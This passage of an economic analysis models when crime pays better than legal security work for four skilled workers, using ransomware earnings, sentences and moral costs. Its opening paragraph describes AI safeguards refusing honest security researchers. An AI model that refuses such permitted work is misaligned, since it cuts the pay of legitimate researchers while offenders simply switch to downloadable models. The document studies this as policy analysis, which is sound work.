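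Safeguards also slow down honest security researchers, because models may refuse their requests too. Suppose the administrator earned her $24,000 by using AI to find and report flaws. The table shows her original choice, with $3,000 of expected punishment and $15,000 of moral cost.

| Effect of safeguards | Value of crime | Legal earnings | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $22,000 | $24,000 | Legal work |
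| Both kinds of pay fall 10% | $18,000 | $21,600 | Legal work |
| Criminal pay falls 5%, legal pay 20% | $20,000 | $19,200 | Crime |

The last row could describe a skilled offender who switches to a downloadable model while honest researchers follow the rules of a commercial one. Companies can avoid this by having their models refuse verified researchers less often, but they tend to verify people through an employer or a public record of past work, and a freelancer in a country with few security jobs may have neither.

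## Break-even calculations for four kinds of skilled worker

The administrator in the earlier examples had an invented criminal offer. The evidence on pay, punishment and legal work allows rougher but more realistic comparisons for four other people:

- A junior programmer in a high-wage country could write code for a fraud team at the $2,000 a month that dark web adverts offer developers.
- A system administrator in a provincial Russian city could take the average Conti salary, with little risk that anyone would extradite him.
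- An experienced intruder, in a country that does extradite, could work as a penetration tester or join a crew of ransomware affiliates.
- A smart-contract specialist could claim bounties for the flaws he finds or use them to steal.

In the table, M marks a measured figure, E an estimate based on published figures and A an assumption.

| Term (per year) | Junior programmer | Administrator | Intruder | Smart-contract specialist |
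|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gross criminal income, g | $24,000 (E) | $21,700 (M) | $150,000 (E) | $500,000 (A) |
| Cost of offending, k | $2,400 (A) | $0 (E) | $30,000 (A) | $50,000 (A) |
| Certainty, p | 1% (E) | 0.1% (A) | 1.4% (E) | 1% (A) |
| Severity, s | $700,000 (A) | $300,000 (A) | $1,000,000 (A) | $480,000 (A) |
| Moral cost, m | $15,000 (A) | $15,000 (A) | $15,000 (A) | $15,000 (A) |
| Chance of legal income | 80% (A) | 80% (A) | 95% (A) | 80% (A) |
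| Legal pay | $90,000 (A) | $19,200 (E) | $120,000 (E) | $50,000 (A) |
| Expected legal earnings, w | $72,000 | $15,400 | $114,000 | $40,000 |
| **Relative payoff of crime** | **−$72,400** | **−$9,000** | **−$23,000** | **+$390,200** |

Only the Conti salary comes directly from records of what offenders earned. The administrator's legal pay comes from two adverts for developers, and the intruder's comes from a ten-year-old survey. The specialist finds five flaws a year, each exposing $100,000, and owners offer 10% bounties but pay only 80% of the time. Costs are a fixed share of criminal income. Most of the evidence on criminal pay predates the AI agents of 2026, so the bottom row is a fair approximation of the payoff without AI.

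### What a prison term costs

Severity has the same parts as in the earlier example of a developer's four-year sentence: lost pay, $50,000 a year for lost freedom and 30% lower earnings for ten years afterwards. Four years is in the middle of recent ransomware sentences. Karen Vardanyan received two years and has to repay $1.2 million, according to Greig (2026) in *Ryuk ransomware operator gets 2-year sentence after extorting victims for $1.2 million*. A member of the Conti conspiracy received four years, according to the Department of Justice's *Ukrainian National Sentenced to Four Years in Prison for Wire Fraud Conspiracy* (2026). Artem Stryzhak, an affiliate of two other gangs, received 70 months, according to Greig (2026) in *Nefilim, Hive ransomware operator given five-year-plus sentence after guilty plea*.

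The $50,000 for lost freedom equals the most that the US government pays per year of wrongful imprisonment to someone not sentenced to death (FindLaw, *28 U.S.C. § 2513*). State schemes range from $5,000 to $200,000 (Barth, *Standardizing Exoneration Compensation Statutes*). *Pain, Suffering and Jury Awards* (Cohen, 2021) uses 514 lawsuit awards and settlements to estimate the cost of the first year in prison at $1.5 million and of the tenth at about $350,000. These figures include lost earnings and come from innocent people who sued successfully, so they are a generous upper limit for an offender.

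### What an affiliate earns

The intruder's criminal income is especially uncertain because it depends on how many people share it. The US Department of Justice alleged that LockBit's developer received at least $100 million as his 20% share of ransoms, which implies about $400 million for affiliates. The National Crime Agency's *LockBit leader unmasked and sanctioned* counts 194 affiliates up to February 2024. An even split over roughly four and a half years would give each about $460,000 a year. The average could be lower if the count leaves out people who had already quit.

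However, an affiliate may be more than one person. Murray and colleagues treat each affiliate as a group of about ten, but many offenders now work alone. The intruder's $150,000 is based on an assumed crew of three.

As a check, the table applies two newer sets of ransom figures to LockBit's negotiation rate and gives the affiliate 80% of each ransom. At least 2,110 LockBit victims entered some kind of negotiation between June 2022 and February 2024, or about 6.5 a year for each affiliate. In the third quarter of 2026, just under 21% of GuidePoint's 29 clients paid, and the average payment was $321,000 (Hinton, 2026, *Fewer Ransomware Victims Pay. Those Who Do Pay More, GuidePoint Finds*). Coveware reported that about a fifth of victims paid in the same quarter, with an average payment of $1.03 million.

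| Basis of the estimate | Per affiliate | Per person, crew of three | Per person, crew of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| LockBit's whole income, 2019–24 | $460,000 | $153,000 | $46,000 |
| LockBit's leaked panel, 2024–25 | $147,000 | $49,000 | $15,000 |
| Average ransom of $321,000, 2026 | $347,000 | $116,000 | $35,000 |
| Average ransom of $1.03 million, 2026 | $1,070,000 | $357,000 | $107,000 |

The last two rows are probably too high for an ordinary affiliate, because companies call in negotiators for serious cases. Even so, the intruder's share could plausibly range from a third of the main table's $150,000 to more than double it.

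### Changing one term at a time

The next table recalculates the relative payoff after a single change. A positive figure means that crime pays better.

| Change | Junior programmer | Administrator | Intruder | Smart-contract specialist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −$72,400 | −$9,000 | −$23,000 | +$390,200 |
| Criminal income up by half | −$61,600 | +$1,850 | +$37,000 | +$615,200 |
| Criminal income doubles | −$50,800 | +$12,700 | +$97,000 | +$840,200 |
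| Chance of legal income down by a fifth | −$58,000 | −$5,900 | −$200 | +$398,200 |
| Certainty doubles | −$79,400 | −$9,300 | −$37,000 | +$385,400 |
| Severity doubles | −$79,400 | −$9,300 | −$37,000 | +$385,400 |
| Ransom income down by a third | No effect | −$16,200 | −$63,000 | No effect |

No row in the table brings the junior programmer close to breaking even from crime. Criminal income is the most uncertain term in his calculation, and he would need to gross about $104,400 to break even, more than four times what the adverts offer. A worse job market alone is unlikely to make crime worthwhile. His chance of legal work would have to fall below about 5%, even allowing for the smaller career he would lose in prison, and he could still take an ordinary job outside programming. He would be at risk of turning to crime if AI let him run his own fraud. The phishing experiment implies an income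 of more than $200,000 a year, which would make crime clearly worthwhile for him, but that figure is probably too high.

The administrator is much closer to breaking even. His moral cost is the most uncertain term, and he would accept the job if it were below $6,000. If it stayed at $15,000, an offer 50% higher would be enough. To cancel that raise, the police would have to increase his yearly risk from 0.1% to about 0.7%, and they can hardly reach him where he is. An exchange that froze 6% of his pay would have the same effect. The last row probably exaggerates what he would lose if ransoms fell, since a gang can keep salaries steady and cut its leaders' profits.

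If the administrator, like some Conti staff, did not know that he worked for criminals, the job would look $6,300 a year better to him than legal work. Telling him the truth would lower the job's value to him by $15,300, the same as a 70% pay cut would. Exposing gangs' recruitment on ordinary job sites may therefore be the cheapest way to reach people like him.

For the intruder, the break-even point is a gross income of about $179,000, which is LockBit's average affiliate income divided among two and a half people. He does better as a penetration tester than in a crew of three, but better still in a crew of two, where he would earn about $230,000. AI that replaces a partner could therefore matter more to him than AI that finds more victims. But if AI raised both his legal pay and his criminal income by half, crime would still leave him $20,000 worse off.

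After his legal prospects fall, crime and legal work are worth almost the same to him, before counting the fact that he now has less career to lose. That reduces the cost of prison by about $160,000 and the expected cost of punishment by $2,200, which makes crime worth about $2,000 more to him than legal work.

Most specialists in this position presumably do not steal, even though stealing has the higher payoff in the table. Most must therefore have a moral cost far above $15,000, face risks that the table leaves out, or find much less valuable flaws. With the other terms unchanged, the specialist's moral cost would have to be about $405,000 a year for him to prefer bounties. If one owner in five fails to pay, even a bounty equal to the whole amount at risk would be too small to change his choice. If owners always paid, the break-even bounty would be about 86% of the amount at risk.

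The amount of money his flaws expose is even less certain. If he found only $24,000 worth a year, he would take home about $21,700 from theft, which after punishment and moral cost would be worth $1,900, the same as his bounties. The simulated scan of recent contracts found flaws worth only $3,694. Theft is therefore attractive to people who find valuable flaws, but someone scanning contracts at random would gain little from either theft or bounties.

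### Which levers matter to whom

The table gives the change in relative payoff, in dollars a year, from a 10% change in each term.

| Term changed by 10% | Junior programmer | Administrator | Intruder | Smart-contract specialist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take-home pay from crime | $2,160 | $2,170 | $12,000 | $45,000 |
| Expected legal earnings | $7,200 | $1,540 | $11,400 | $4,000 |
| Moral cost | $1,500 | $1,500 | $1,500 | $1,500 |
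| Certainty or severity | $700 | $30 | $1,400 | $480 |

The junior programmer responds most to legal pay, while the administrator and the specialist respond most to criminal pay. The specialist hardly responds to anything else. The two kinds of pay matter almost equally to the intruder. Punishment has the smallest effect on all four workers, but governments may be able to change it by more than 10%. The intruder's yearly risk of punishment could conceivably rise from 1.4% to 5%, which would cost him $36,000, whereas his salary is unlikely to triple.

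The junior column shows only where his incentives lie, since subsidising every junior programmer could still be a wasteful way to prevent crime.

### Offenders who keep their jobs

The yearly test assumes that anyone who turns to crime gives up legal work, but Goldberg and Martin kept their jobs at companies that helped ransomware victims. In July 2026 another negotiator, hired to represent victims, was sentenced to 70 months in prison for helping their attackers (Fadilpašić, 2026, *Ransomware negotiator jailed for 70 months after he just helped infect victims*).

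If the intruder keeps his job and earns a third of the criminal income in the evenings, he takes home $40,000 from crime. He subtracts $14,000 for expected punishment and $15,000 for moral cost, but not his salary, because he still earns it. Crime therefore leaves him $11,000 better off, although it would have been a bad choice as a full-time career.

This changes the ranking, because doubling the certainty of punishment now turns a gain of $11,000 into a loss of $3,000. Higher legal pay helps only by giving him more to lose if he is caught. A 10% raise would increase his expected punishment by about $1,100. Employers could also raise the risk for someone with a legal job, for example by requiring two people to handle each negotiation, but this would not affect a gang member who has no legal job.

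Doubling his prison sentence would be less effective than doubling his total loss from punishment, because his ten years of lower earnings afterwards would stay the same. If the sentence rose from four years to eight, he would lose twice as much pay and freedom while in prison, but his total loss would rise by about 65%. Crime in the evenings would still leave him about $1,800 better off.

### Other values of moral cost, risk and impatience

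Changing the moral cost changes some of the workers' choices but not the order of the other factors. At a moral cost of zero, the administrator would join the gang, while the junior programmer and the full-time intruder would stay in legal work. At $60,000, the administrator would refuse even a doubled salary, but the intruder would still switch if his criminal income doubled.

The value assigned to a year in prison matters more. With Cohen's values of $1.5 million for the first year and $350,000 for each of the next three, expected punishment would rise to about $47,000 for the intruder and $30,500 for the junior programmer. Punishment would then affect the junior programmer's choice more than criminal pay, though still less than legal work. The administrator's expected punishment would be only about $2,700, so it would still affect his choice least.

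Risk aversion makes the largest difference for the intruder. Up to 114 of LockBit's 194 affiliates never received a ransom, even though they had paid thousands to join. Suppose he has the same 41% chance of being paid and still takes home $120,000 on average. If his utility is the square root of his income and crime is his only source of income, that gamble is worth only $49,500 to him. Crime then falls $93,500 short of legal work, and doubling his criminal income would not close the gap. Legal earnings now affect the comparison most, ahead of criminal pay. The gamble would be worth more to him if he kept his salary.

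Theft still has the higher payoff for the specialist if he finds one flaw worth $2.5 million every five years instead of five smaller ones a year. With the same square-root utility, the theft is worth a guaranteed $90,000 a year to him and the bounty only $6,400. After punishment and moral cost, his advantage from theft drops from $390,200 to about $64,000.

Impatience further weakens the deterrent effect of punishment, especially of long sentences. Polinsky and Shavell (1999), in *On the Disutility and Discounting of Imprisonment and the Theory of Deterrence*, point out that the first year in prison may be the worst even for patient people, because the stigma and shock come early. Cohen's falling value for each additional year is consistent with this.

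At a discount rate of 25% a year, the intruder's four-year sentence costs him about $547,000 instead of $1 million, and an eight-year sentence costs only 30% more than the four-year one. A delay before arrest reduces the cost further. Stryzhak carried out attacks in 2021, and Spanish police arrested him in June 2024. If the intruder also expected to remain free for three years, his expected punishment would fall from $14,000 to about $3,900. An intruder this impatient would keep attacking in the evenings even if police doubled his chance of arrest.

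### Why a small change can matter

The $15,000 moral cost is that of someone unusually willing to offend. If moral cost is instead normally distributed among 100,000 people with the intruder's skills and prospects, with a mean of $150,000 and a standard deviation of $50,000, crime is $158,000 worse than legal work for the average person. Crime is the better choice only for the about 79 people who would pay more than $8,000 a year for the thrill of it.

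If criminal income then rises by 5%, the average person's relative payoff improves from −$158,000 to −$152,000, which doesn't change what they do. But the threshold moves by $6,000, and the number of people for whom crime is better rises by half, to about 118. The exact increase depends on how many people are in the tail of the distribution, which nobody has measured, but the average would not show the change in any case.

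If each of the 39 additional people caused $1 million in losses a year, the total would be $39 million. A measure that prevented the rise would be worth up to $390 a year for each person in the group, even though it would change the choices of fewer than 0.1% of them.

Harm may also vary widely among those who do offend. Abrams (2013) reproduces estimates in which the average American burglary costs $5,267 and the median only $927, because a few cost far more than the rest. Ransomware has similar outliers. LockBit claimed to have expelled an affiliate who attacked a children's hospital in December 2022, but he stayed and built 127 more attacks, compared with an average of about 47 among the 148 affiliates who built any. Keeping one person like him in legal work would prevent more harm than deterring several typical newcomers.

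### What the calculation leaves out

The four comparisons can't predict how many people will offend, because we don't know how many people have each set of skills, how strongly their morals deter them or how often they are offered criminal work. People also act on what they expect to earn, which may differ from the true average. Many of the LockBit affiliates who earned nothing would have done better in almost any paid job, so a calculation using the true averages would have wrongly predicted that they would stay out.

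Competition would change the figures as soon as people acted on them. If AI raised the intruder's gross income from $150,000 to $225,000, others with the same prospects would join until that income fell back towards his break-even point of $179,000. Some of this may already be happening. *Ransomware gangs keep multiplying, even as fewer victims pay* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports a record 2,830 ransomware victims and more active gangs in the third quarter of 2026, but fewer victims paying. No group accounted for more than 6% of Coveware's cases. The rows for higher criminal income therefore show what an early adopter might gain and overstate what latecomers would earn.

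Many people would never consider crime at any price, and others never receive an offer, so changes in the tables don't affect either group. If these people make up 99% of skilled workers rather than 90%, a change in pay could draw only a tenth as many people into crime.
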